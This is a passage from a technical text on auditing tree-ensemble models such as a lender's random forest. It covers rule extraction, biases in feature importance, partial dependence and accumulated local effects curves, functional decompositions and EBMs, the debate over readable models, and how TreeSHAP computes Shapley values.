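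The second constraint sets the budget $K$. If every $a_i^t$ is 1, $K$ limits the number of rules. If $a_i^t$ is the depth of the node, $K$ limits the total number of conditions, so a budget of 12 allows 12 rules with one condition each or four rules with three conditions each. The value of $a_i^t$ can also be the number of different features in the rule. The third constraint gives every rule outside the list a weight of zero.

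An auditor seldom knows the right budget in advance, so Liu and colleagues recommend solving the problem for a range of sizes. On a data set about wind, accuracy on new cases rose sharply up to 16 rules and hardly at all afterwards. The exact algorithm extracts 20 rules from 100 small trees in under two seconds when there are 1,000 rows, but it needs nearly an hour for 500 trees of depth four and 10,000 rows. A faster algorithm replaces the budget with a penalty and improves one tree at a time, starting each list from the previous one. It computed lists for 50 penalty settings from 500 trees of depth seven in about five minutes. Its lists are somewhat less accurate, and unlike the exact algorithm, it does not guarantee finding the best list.

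In the household income example, ten extracted rules had an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.50 on new cases, compared with 0.28 for the single tree and 0.55 for the 500 trees. Liu and colleagues also tested lists of 10 to 25 rules on 25 data sets with numerical outcomes. The lists' $R^2$ was about 8 per cent higher than FIRE's when the ensemble's trees had depth three, 20 per cent higher at depth five and 50 per cent higher at depth seven, where the ability to shorten rules matters most. Lists of ten rules typically had an $R^2$ about 10 per cent lower than the full ensemble's.

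These results show strong accuracy but do not measure fidelity. The method uses the ensemble only to supply candidate rules, then fits their weights to recorded outcomes. If two models have $R^2$ values of 0.55 and 0.50, their predictions must correlate with income at 0.74 or more and 0.71 or more, respectively, but from these figures alone the two sets of predictions could have a correlation of only 0.05 with each other. Ten rules taken from the ensemble probably match it much more closely. An auditor can check by comparing the rules' predictions with the ensemble's, and can improve the match by refitting with the ensemble's scores in place of $y$. Mairhöfer and colleagues used this approach for RuleFit, Node Harvest and SIRUS.

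### A scorecard for intensive care

Liu and colleagues present their lists as scorecards, like those that doctors and courts already use. Their example predicts how long a patient will stay in intensive care, from 21,023 admissions and 217 features recorded in the first 24 hours. A single tree had an $R^2$ of 0.21, an ensemble of 1,000 trees reached 0.32, and ten rules reached 0.31. These are the four most important rules:

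| Conditions | Change in predicted stay |
|---|---|
| on a ventilator; at least 9 kinds of diagnosis; at least 10 measurements of breath volume | +2.93 days |
| on a ventilator; not in the cardiac surgery unit; no non-invasive ventilation | +2.35 days |
| on a ventilator; at least 17 kinds of diagnosis; no pressure support | +3.05 days |
| highest plateau pressure (a measure of pressure in the lungs) at most 23.35 | −1.82 days |

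To predict a patient's stay, a doctor starts with the average stay and adds the contribution of every rule the patient meets. The rules overlap, so a patient who meets the first three gets an extra 8.33 days. The ranking uses a measure that Friedman and Popescu proposed, $|\text{contribution}| \times \sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the share of patients a rule covers.

A list this short makes suspicious features easy to spot. Four of the ten rules use the number of diagnosis codes, which Liu and colleagues describe as codes at admission. Hospitals commonly assign such codes after discharge, for billing. If that happened here, longer stays would lead to more codes, and part of the model's accuracy would come from information doctors do not have on the first day. Deng gives this kind of error, called leakage, as a reason for extracting rules. Someone who saw only the ensemble's $R^2$ would have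 no reason to check when the hospital recorded the codes.

### Conditions that lie on no path

No tree in the lender's forest tests both income and debt, so no path contains the condition "income is high and debt is low", which decides every case with short tenure. A method that picks rules from the trees cannot extract this condition, whatever its budget. Liu and colleagues prove that their list predicts nearly as well as the best possible list of the same size, but they compare it only with lists of rules that the ensemble contains.

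The list of three rules combines high income and low debt only through the weights. For someone with short tenure, high income adds one vote and low debt adds another, and together they reach the threshold of two. Friedman and Popescu say that two features interact if the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other. By this definition, income and debt do not interact in the lender's score, because low debt adds one vote whatever the income, so a test for interactions in the score would correctly find none. The dependence arises only when the lender compares the score with the threshold, so an auditor who wants to explain decisions has to look for it there.

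Rules that each combine two features can also add up to an effect of only one. A list might add one point for "high income and low debt" and one point for "high income and high debt". Both rules use income and debt together, but their sum is one point for high income. For this reason, Friedman and Popescu recommend studying the whole equation instead of single rules. With ten rules, there are at most 1,024 combinations of rules that a person can meet, so a computer can easily add up the weights for each combination and report which ones cross the threshold.

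Another solution is to grow new trees on the forest's decisions and extract rules from the new trees. A new tree that splits on income and then on debt would contain the missing combination as a path. Mairhöfer and colleagues grew new trees for RuleFit, Node Harvest and SIRUS, though they fitted them to the forest's predictions rather than its decisions. Because the lender never used the new trees, an auditor has to check the rules against the original forest.

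### Reading the list and checking what is missing

The developers of these methods mostly judge readability by counting rules or conditions. Liu and Mazumder count 13 conditions in one of their census lists and 33 in RuleFit's, while Liu and colleagues limit their lists to 25 rules. These counts do not test whether a person can work out the model's prediction from the list. In the *Titanic* list, for example, a reader might wrongly take the prediction from the most specific rule, which gives women in first or second class a 95 per cent chance of survival. SIRUS averages all seven rules, and for a woman in first class who paid more than £10.50 and travelled without parents or children, the average is 64 per cent.

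An auditor can use the rules in the list to decide what to check more closely. Friedman and Popescu illustrate their method with a rule for predicting who goes to bars and night clubs, which covers unmarried people aged 18 to 33 who rent their homes. If a lender's list contained the same conditions, the auditor would know to ask about age and marital status, which anti-discrimination law covers in many countries. The auditor would then test the ensemble itself, for example by changing marital status in real rows, because refitting can alter a rule's weight, as it did in the lender's two-rule list, where long tenure fell from 2 votes to 1.5.

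The absence of a rule that uses marital status is weak evidence that the ensemble ignores it. The list contains ten of the 32,000 rules, and the selection favours rules that affect many people. Suppose one rule lowers the score by 0.3 for 1 per cent of applicants, and another lowers it by 0.1 for half of them. The second accounts for nearly three times as much variation in the scores, so a method that minimises squared error would normally keep it and drop the first, although the first does more harm to each person it affects. RuleFit makes this worse by penalising rules that cover very few people, since they rest on little data. A rule that uses marital status may also drop out because a rule about housing covers nearly the same people.

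An auditor who has the model file can look for a particular column without extracting rules. A program can search all 32,000 rules for marital status in moments, count the applicants who meet each rule that uses it, and add up those rules' effect on each person's score.

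## Ranking features and drawing their effects

Searching the trees for one column helps an auditor who already suspects it. To decide which columns to suspect, auditors usually start by ranking all the features. Most software ranks them by importance, computed either from the splits in the trees or from how much shuffling a feature's values increases the model's error.

### Two measures of importance

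Impurity importance costs almost nothing, because the algorithm computes what it needs while growing the trees. The impurity of a node measures how mixed the outcomes of its training rows are. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the Gini impurity, $\Gamma = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of rows with a "yes". It is 0 when all the rows agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. A split that sends the $n_t$ rows of node $t$ to two nodes $l$ and $r$ reduces the impurity by

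$$\Delta(t) = \Gamma(t) - \frac{n_l}{n_t}\Gamma(l) - \frac{n_r}{n_t}\Gamma(r)$$

The importance of feature $j$ is the sum of these reductions over all the splits that use it, each weighted by the share of rows that reach the node, divided by the number of trees $B$:

$$\text{Imp}_j = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{t \in S_b(j)} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t)$$

Here $S_b(j)$ is the set of splits on feature $j$ in tree $b$. Suppose that the lender's records agree with the forest's decisions, that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and that the auditor uses the equivalent tree with four leaves. Tenure then scores 0.28, debt 0.13 and income 0.06. Income and debt play the same part in the rule "tenure is long, or income is high and debt is low". Debt scores twice as much only because this tree splits on it last, when the split determines the decision. An equally small tree that split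 on debt before income would reverse the two scores. Such differences partly average out in a large forest.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced together with random forests in 2001, treats the finished model as a black box. A program shuffles one column among the rows, runs the model again and measures how much the average error grows:

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

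In this formula, $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its value of feature $j$ replaced by one from another row, and $L$ is the error, for example 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Software for random forests usually tests each tree on the rows left out of its training sample, about a third of them. For the lender, shuffling changes an applicant's tenure half of the time, and the change flips the decision for three of the four combinations of income and debt. The error rate therefore rises from 0 to 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. Income and debt both score 0.125.

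Both measures describe how much a feature helps the model predict correctly, which differs from how much the feature affects people. Suppose a model favours one of two regions whose residents repay equally often. Shuffling the region column would change who gets a loan but leave the error rate about the same, so the permutation importance of region would be close to zero. An auditor can detect the effect by counting how many decisions change after the shuffle, as when checking a feature that a surrogate leaves out. This count needs no outcome labels.

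### Features with many values

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested these rankings on simulated data in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. Each dataset had 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. At first no feature was related to the outcome, so a sound measure should have treated all five alike. But over 1,000 runs, a standard random forest gave much higher impurity importance to the continuous feature and to those with many categories. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five features, but it varied most for the one with 20 categories, so that feature could rank first in a single run.

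They then made the two-category feature informative. When the outcome was "yes" for 30 per cent of one category and 70 per cent of the other, impurity importance still failed to pick out this feature, while permutation importance ranked it first in 93 per cent of runs. With shares of 45 and 55 per cent, permutation importance ranked it first in only 19 per cent of runs, about as often as guessing among five features would.

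Impurity rankings tend to overrate features with many categories because the algorithm tries every possible split and keeps the best. It can divide two categories in one way, four in seven ways and 20 in 524,287 ways, and with so many tries some split will look good by chance. In an audit, this matters most for protected attributes. The ranking tends to place a sex column with two values too low and a region column with 20 values too high.

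Strobl and colleagues proposed choosing the splitting feature with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. They also drew each tree's sample without replacement, because repeated rows exaggerate chance patterns. In the same simulations, this forest ranked the informative feature first in 37 per cent of runs when its link to the outcome was weakest and 99 per cent when it was strongest.

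A faster correction keeps the ordinary forest. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) let the algorithm choose at each split from the real features and copies of them with the rows shuffled. A shuffled copy has as many possible splits as the original but carries no information, so any importance it gains is bias. The program subtracts the copy's importance from the original's. This takes hardly longer than computing the uncorrected measure. The correction is available in ranger, a widely used program for random forests.

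### Features that overlap

Suppose the lender's table records tenure in two columns, one in years and one in months, and tree 1 uses one column while tree 3 uses the other. The forest still makes the same decisions, but shuffling the column in tree 1 now produces an error rate of 0.125, and shuffling the column in tree 3 produces 0.25. The importance of tenure, 0.375, is split between the two columns, and one of them ranks no higher than income or debt. A ranking can therefore hide a model's heavy dependence on a characteristic that several columns record. Shuffling both columns together, with the same new order of rows, gives 0.375 again.

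Overlap between features can also raise the importance of those that have no effect. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues simulated 12 features, four of which had a correlation of 0.9 with one another. One of these four had no effect on the outcome, but the trees often split on it instead of the features with strong effects that it resembled. At the first split, when the algorithm could choose from several features, the trees used this feature and another correlated feature with a weak effect more often than uncorrelated features with strong effects.

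Whether such borrowed importance is an error depends on the purpose. According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, it can help geneticists, because a marker close to the relevant gene still shows them where to look. For the same reason, it could help an auditor who is looking for proxies. But an auditor who must report what the lender's model uses needs to know whether the importance comes from the model's splits or from the shuffling.

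### Rows that describe nobody

Shuffling a column also creates rows describing people who cannot exist. In the example with two age groups, no applicant under 28 had long tenure, but shuffling tenure would produce 22-year-olds with ten years in the same job. Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of pregnant men in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. The training data contain no such rows, so the model's predictions for them depend on how its splits extend into regions without data.

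For example, an outcome may depend only on feature $x_1$, while a second feature, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Real rows usually have high values of both features or low values of both. Shuffling $x_2$ produces some rows with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$. Some trees group such a row with cases that are high on both features, and other trees group it with cases that are low on both. The forest's prediction therefore changes with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ seem important even though the outcome does not depend on it.

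In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch used ten features that were independent except for one correlated pair. The first five, including the pair, had equal effects on the outcome. Rankings from random forests and neural networks placed the pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20 per cent larger. A linear model gave the correct ranking. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

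How much ordinary shuffling distorts feature importance depends on the type of model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, predicted house prices in the Boston area with three models. For a linear regression with pair terms, the importance of a zoning feature was about 220 after ordinary shuffling and 0.72 after a shuffle that avoided unrealistic rows. The random forest's ranking hardly changed. This is probably because a forest can only average outcomes from its training data, so it still predicts a normal price for an impossible house, whereas a linear formula can extrapolate without limit. But the forest in their version of the ten-feature simulation did overrate the correlated pair.

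### Corrections and what they measure

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among rows for which the new value is plausible, which gives conditional importance. Strobl and colleagues shuffle within groups of similar rows, defined by the forest's own splits on the related features. Borgonovo and colleagues convert every feature to a normal distribution and predict the feature being shuffled from all the others. They then shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, add them to the predictions and convert the result back to the original scale. The new values stay within the observed range, and the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal.

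The other remedy is to train a new model without the feature and see how much worse it predicts. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the formula as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f_{-j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$. On hourly records of a bicycle-hire scheme, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling and low when they trained a new forest after shuffling it.

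Software now offers both corrections. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, includes an example with two features that have a correlation of 0.8, only one of which affects the outcome. Its conditional measure correctly gives the other feature no importance, whereas ordinary shuffling can mislead. According to *LUCID* (2026), the two corrections give proportional importance scores in theory when the error is squared and the smaller model is the best possible. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) concludes that it is unclear which is preferable in practice, since one requires a model of the feature given all the others and the other requires a new model of the outcome.

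Unlike ordinary shuffling, however, both corrections measure what a feature adds to the information in the other columns. In the simulation with ten features, the true conditional importance of the correlated pair fell from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, although the effect of each feature on the outcome stayed the same. In the lender's table with tenure in years and in months, both columns would have a conditional importance of exactly zero, even though tenure matters more to the lender's decisions than any other fact. Each column can be calculated from the other, so a new forest trained without one of them would predict just as well.

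The same thing can happen to a protected attribute. If a model splits directly on sex, and the table also contains a form of address such as "Mr" or "Ms", the conditional importance of sex will be close to zero. A lender that reported this figure could make it look as if the model did not use sex at all. An auditor should therefore shuffle related columns as a group. A refitted model is evidence about whether the lender needs a column, but it does not show how the model in service treats people. The auditor should also repeat the calculation, because results can vary between random shuffles.

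### Drawing a feature's effect

An importance score has no direction. It shows that debt matters to the lender's forest, but not whether debt helps or harms an applicant. For that, an auditor can draw a partial dependence curve. The program sets the feature to one value in every row, leaves everything else unchanged, runs the model and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for other values:

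$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{\,j=v}\big)$$

If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, setting everyone's debt to low makes the model approve the four kinds with long tenure and the two with short tenure and high income, or 3/4 of applicants. Setting everyone's debt to high makes it approve only the four with long tenure, or 1/2. High debt therefore lowers the approval rate by 25 percentage points. It lowers the average score from 0.75 to 0.42, a difference of one third, because debt controls exactly one vote in three whatever the applicant's other features.

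The 25-point drop comes entirely from applicants with short tenure and high income, like Ben. Individual curves, which each follow one person while a feature changes, show that debt changes the decision for these applicants from approval to refusal. For the other three combinations of tenure and income, the decision does not depend on debt. The partial dependence curve averages the four individual curves and matches none of them, so its drop could be misread as a small effect of debt on everybody.

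An average can also be flat when a feature affects every applicant's prediction. Suppose that a model approves 70 per cent of younger applicants with few credit cards and 50 per cent of those with many, and that the figures are reversed for older applicants. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 60 per cent at either number of cards, which makes cards look irrelevant. If only a fifth of applicants are young, the curve rises from 54 to 66 per cent, which roughly describes the older majority but is the wrong direction for the young. Individual curves would show some lines falling and others rising, and an auditor who coloured them by age group would see that having more cards lowers approval for the young. It is therefore worth drawing a separate average for each group that the law protects, even if the model has no column for that group.

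Partial dependence, like shuffling, creates impossible rows, such as 22-year-olds with ten years of tenure. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each person's curve as a solid line only over values that are plausible for that person. They warn against averaging just the solid parts, because different people would then contribute to different parts of the average curve, and differences in their other features could produce its slope.

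Accumulated local effects, a type of curve from 2020, avoid most of the problem by moving each person only a short way. The program cuts the feature's range into intervals with end points $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and, within each interval, uses only the $n_k$ people who are already there. It scores each of them at both ends of the interval, averages the differences and adds up the averages from left to right:

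$$\text{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big[f\big(x_i^{\,j=z_k}\big) - f\big(x_i^{\,j=z_{k-1}}\big)\Big]$$

$I_k$ is the set of people in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains the value $v$. An applicant who earns 31,000 is scored at, say, 30,000 and 32,000 but never at 90,000. These curves are still averages, so opposite effects can also cancel out in them.

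### Splitting a score into curves and pairs

Curves would be more useful if an auditor could add them up to recover the score, and knew what was missing when they did not. A functional decomposition provides this. It writes the model as a constant, plus one function per feature, plus one function per pair of features, and so on:

$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

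The lender's score, counted in votes, comes apart as follows when all kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Part | Contribution in votes |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.75 |
| Tenure | +0.75 if long, −0.75 if short |
| Debt | +0.5 if low, −0.5 if high |
| Income | +0.25 if high, −0.25 if low |
| Tenure and income together | −0.25 if long and high, or short and low; +0.25 otherwise |

Ben, with short tenure, high income and high debt, gets 1.75 − 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 vote. The first four lines are the "grove" of one-question rules that came close to the forest's score, and adding the pair reproduces the score exactly. Reproducing the decision would also require a part for all three features together, because when tenure is short, the decision depends on income and debt jointly.

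Without further conditions, the same model has many decompositions, because moving a constant from a pair of features to a single feature doesn't change the total. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to choose one for tree ensembles. The method assigns each leaf to the features on its path, so the leaf "tenure is short and income is high" of tree 1 goes into a table for tenure and income. It then purifies the table by subtracting the average of each row and column and moving those averages to the single-feature curves, until no single-feature effect remains in the table.

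Correlated features make purification harder because the averages then depend on which combinations occur. The Hoeffding decomposition handles this by requiring each pair function to average to zero, among real people, at every value of either feature. Statisticians have long known that this decomposition is unique but could not easily compute it from data. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) presents a way to compute it for tree ensembles.

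TreeHFD works on one tree at a time, then adds up the results for all the trees. The tree's thresholds cut each feature into intervals and each pair of features into a grid. TreeHFD gives every interval and grid cell an unknown value, then chooses the values by least squares so that they add up to the tree's output for the people in a sample and come as close as possible to the required averages of zero. By default, it does not go beyond pairs of features. Each calculation stays small because one tree rarely uses more than a few features, but the work grows exponentially with the depth of the trees. The method requires the model file and a sample of data.

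Bénard first tested the algorithm on simulated data with six correlated features, where the true decomposition was known. The errors in the estimated parts were small for 100 boosted trees, but several times larger for some parts of a random forest, which approximated the underlying function less well. On nine public data sets, the single features and pairs together explained 97 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the boosted model's output. In data on Californian house prices, the curve for longitude had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area. A widely used program for Shapley values, which also divides a model's output among features and pairs, largely failed to show the peak.

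These results suggest that even fairly deep boosted ensembles often behave almost like a sum of single-feature curves and pairwise effects. But an error that is small on average can be large for some people. If the sum misses 1 per cent of the variance, it could be exactly right for 99 per cent of applicants and wrong by a full standard deviation of the score for the rest. On the nutrition data set, the sum reproduced 97 per cent of the variation in the model's output, but the model accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in the outcome. The data set with 81 features has 3,240 possible pairs, far more than anyone would look at.

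### Ensembles that are nothing but curves

An ensemble whose trees each split only once is exactly a sum of one-feature curves. If no path has more than two splits, it is a sum of these curves and two-feature effects. Yang and colleagues use this to interpret ordinary XGBoost models exactly. With ten features, a model of depth two has at most ten curves and 45 two-feature effects. In one simulation, they pruned such a model to five curves and one two-feature effect, and its error on new cases fell.

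An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is restricted during training to functions of single features and pairs of features. Microsoft Research developed it, and the models that Tan, Caruana and colleagues used to study COMPAS belong to the same family. According to *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* (2022), an EBM builds each feature's curve from small trees that split only on that feature, and each pair's function from depth-two trees that split only on that pair. The algorithm cycles through the features, then fits the pairs to what the curves leave unexplained. An ordinary ensemble of depth-two trees has the same form, but its training algorithm picks the best split at each step from any feature.

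The resulting curves are the model itself, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on a surrogate. They still need careful reading. For yes-or-no outcomes, the contributions add up on the log-odds scale, where a contribution of 0.5 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but a probability of 95 per cent only to 97 per cent. Correlated columns can divide an effect between them, as in the table with two tenure columns. Bénard also found that an EBM can draw a curve for a feature that has no effect but correlates with other features, and that its parts can be unstable when there are many features.

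Yang and colleagues measured what the limits cost in accuracy. They compared an EBM with XGBoost models of different depths, using simulated credit approvals and real records of bicycle rentals:

| Model | Credit approvals: AUC (higher is better) | Bicycle rentals: error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 0.745 | 0.662 |
| XGBoost, depth 2 | 0.754 | 0.413 |
| XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.754 | 0.401 |
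| XGBoost, depth 5 | 0.753 | 0.395 |
| EBM | 0.753 | 0.417 |

On the credit data, the EBM performed as well as the best model, and even curves without pairs came within 0.01 of it. On the bicycle data, the EBM's error was about 6 per cent higher than the deepest model's, and the error without pairs was 68 per cent higher. Pairs matter there because rentals peak in the commuting hours on working days but around midday at weekends. This evidence is limited because the credit data were artificial and the researchers were promoting their own shallow ensembles over EBMs.

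A larger study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs were among the best for numerical outcomes, but for yes-or-no outcomes the ranking changed from one data set to the next. The study included no large tree ensembles, so it can help in choosing a readable model to try, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy that model loses compared with an ensemble. None of these comparisons include the tabular foundation models that now lead on many small and medium tables.

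### The dispute over readable models

If readable models are nearly as accurate, a lender may have no good reason to use a forest that needs explaining. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the work by Borgonovo and colleagues, argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones from the start. An explanation that differs from the model is wrong for some people, who may then be given a false reason for a refusal. If the explanation always matched the model, organisations could use it instead.

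Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Many different models usually predict about equally well on the same data. Statisticians call this group the Rashomon set, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older review which found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

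Critics can answer that the remaining tenth may matter a great deal. If a more accurate model would detect more cases of heart disease, choosing the simpler one for its readability means missing those cases. Bénard says that transparent models usually have limited accuracy, and proposes the decomposition to keep the accuracy while still showing most of the model's structure. Breiman also argues that an accurate model can teach people more about the world than a readable one. However, the accuracy gains from more complex models tend to be small in credit scoring, and there were none in Yang's simulated example.

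The objection that explanations are unfaithful is weaker for exact methods. The single tree with four leaves always gives the same decision as the lender's forest, and the table of votes reproduces the forest's score. Rudin could reply that the lender should then use the tree itself, which is a fair point for a forest of three trees but not for one of 500 deep trees. Even for a forest that large, a computer can sometimes prove particular facts, such as that a column never affects a decision.

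Readability is also harder to establish than people in the debate often assume. An EBM with 17 features can have 17 curves and 136 pairwise terms, and Izza and colleagues found unnecessary conditions even in small trees. Billa and colleagues see no objective way to compare the readability of different kinds of model, so they use proxies such as tree size. Finding the smallest counterfactual can also be hard for a computer when an EBM has pairwise terms, because the puzzle used to show this difficulty, placing cameras at junctions, is a sum of such terms compared with a threshold.

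A readable model removes the doubt about whether the explanation matches the model, and resolving that doubt is a large part of auditing a forest. But a readable model does not expose proxies. For example, a curve for tenure does not show how old the applicants with long service are.

Much of the disagreement is about facts that a developer can measure. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models, adding complexity step by step and measuring the gain each time. An auditor can ask the lender for these figures, and for the accuracy of an EBM and the model in service on the same recent cases, overall and for each group. If the two are about equally accurate, the lender has to justify using the ensemble on other grounds. If the ensemble is much more accurate, the auditor has to explain it.

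## Dividing one score among the features with Shapley values

Importance scores and effect curves describe how a model behaves on average, but a refused applicant usually wants to know how it produced their own score. An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in that score. The most common attributions are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a scoring model, Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in the reference data among the features. The reference data is the set of rows the applicant is compared with.

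### The formula

For a model with a set $N$ of $p$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of features that does not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the person's values for the features in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in that expectation from also learning the value of feature $i$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the change from learning feature $i$'s value, averaged over all orders of the features.

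Take an applicant to the lender with long tenure, high income and low debt, and suppose that each feature is an independent coin toss in the reference data. These are the expected outputs:

| Known features | Expected votes | Expected approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.75 | 0.625 |
| tenure | 2.5 | 1 |
| income | 2 | 0.75 |
| debt | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| tenure and income | 2.5 | 1 |
| tenure and debt | 3 | 1 |
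| income and debt | 2.5 | 1 |
| all three | 3 | 1 |

Tenure adds 0.75 votes if one learns it first, 0.5 after income alone, 0.75 after debt alone, and 0.5 if one learns it last. It comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and directly after income or after debt in a sixth each. The weighted average is 0.625, or 5/8. The same calculation for the other features, and for the decision instead of the votes, gives these shares:

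| Feature | Share in the votes | Share in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 5/8 | 5/24 |
| Debt | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Income | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Total | 5/4 | 3/8 |

The totals are the gaps between this applicant and the average, 3 votes against 1.75 and an approval against an approval rate of 5/8.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the gap that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the whole gap. A feature that never changes the expected output gets a share of zero. Two features that always change it by the same amount get equal shares. If a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

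Averaging over all orders matters because any single order is arbitrary. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) criticises the older Saabas method, a heuristic that follows the person's path through a tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that point. Suppose a tree approves only applicants with high income and low debt, and tests income first. For an approved applicant, the expected approval rate rises from 1/4 to 1/2 after the income test and from 1/2 to 1 after the debt test. The Saabas method therefore gives debt twice as much credit as income, although the rule treats them alike. The Shapley value of each feature is 3/8.

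The shares in the votes also follow from splitting the lender's score into contributions from single features and pairs of features. Here, the applicant gets +0.75 for tenure, +0.5 for debt, +0.25 for income and −0.25 for the combination of tenure and income. The Shapley values divide the −0.25 equally between tenure and income, which gives 0.625 for tenure, 0.5 for debt and 0.125 for income. A single number per feature therefore doesn't show which part of its share depends on another feature.

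### How TreeSHAP works

Thirty features form more than a billion possible sets, so a program cannot go through them all for every applicant. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that avoids this by working through the leaves of one tree at a time.

Each leaf adds its value, multiplied by one factor for each feature on its path, to the expected output. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the person meets the path's conditions on it and 0 otherwise. For an unknown feature, it is the share of training rows that took that branch. In tree 1, the leaf "tenure is short and income is high" approves, so its value is 1. For the applicant with long tenure and high income, the tenure factor is 1/2 if tenure is unknown and 0 if it is known. The income factor is 1/2 if income is unknown and 1 if it is known. The leaf therefore adds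 1/4 when neither feature is known, 1/2 when only income is known, and 0 whenever tenure is known.

A path with six features has 64 subsets of known features. The weight in the Shapley formula depends only on how many features are in the subset, so TreeSHAP stores one total for each subset size, seven in all. It updates these totals as it goes down the tree, in a step called EXTEND. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) expresses the same bookkeeping as the multiplication of polynomials, in which the power of $y$ counts the known features. For the leaf above, the product is

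$$\tfrac12\,\big(\tfrac12 + y\big) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 y$$

The first bracketless factor belongs to tenure, which contributes nothing when known, and the bracket belongs to income.

To find one feature's share, a step called UNWIND removes that feature's factor. Removing tenure's factor leaves $\tfrac12 + y$, which means 1/2 if income is unknown and 1 if it is known. The average over the two orders is 3/4. Learning tenure changes its factor from 1/2 to 0, so tenure's share from this leaf is −1/2 × 3/4 = −3/8. Income's share from the same leaf is +1/8.

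The algorithm then adds up the leaves. The leaf "tenure is long" gives tenure +1/2, and the refusing leaf adds nothing because its value is 0. Tree 1 therefore contributes 1/8 for tenure and 1/8 for income. Tree 2 contributes 1/2 for debt, and tree 3 contributes 1/2 for tenure. Because the score is a sum over the trees, the algorithm can add these contributions to get the table's totals of 5/8 for tenure, 1/2 for debt and 1/8 for income.

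The running time for one person is proportional to $T L D^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ is the largest number of leaves in any tree and $D$ is the greatest depth. For 500 trees of depth six, that is about 1.2 million elementary steps, which take a fraction of a second.

### Faster and more stable versions

*Linear TreeShap* reduced the factor $D^2$ to $D$, but it suffers from rounding errors in deep trees. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that Linear TreeShap's error could be $10^{15}$ times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. The error comes from recovering the polynomial's coefficients, which greatly magnifies small errors as trees get deeper.

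TreeGrad-Shap and two other algorithms from 2026 avoid the coefficients by turning the sum over subsets into an integral. Suppose that one knows each of the other features with probability $t$, independently. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average effect in this situation, averaged again over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. For a single leaf this gives

$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i} \big(1 - t + t\,q_j\big)\,dt$$

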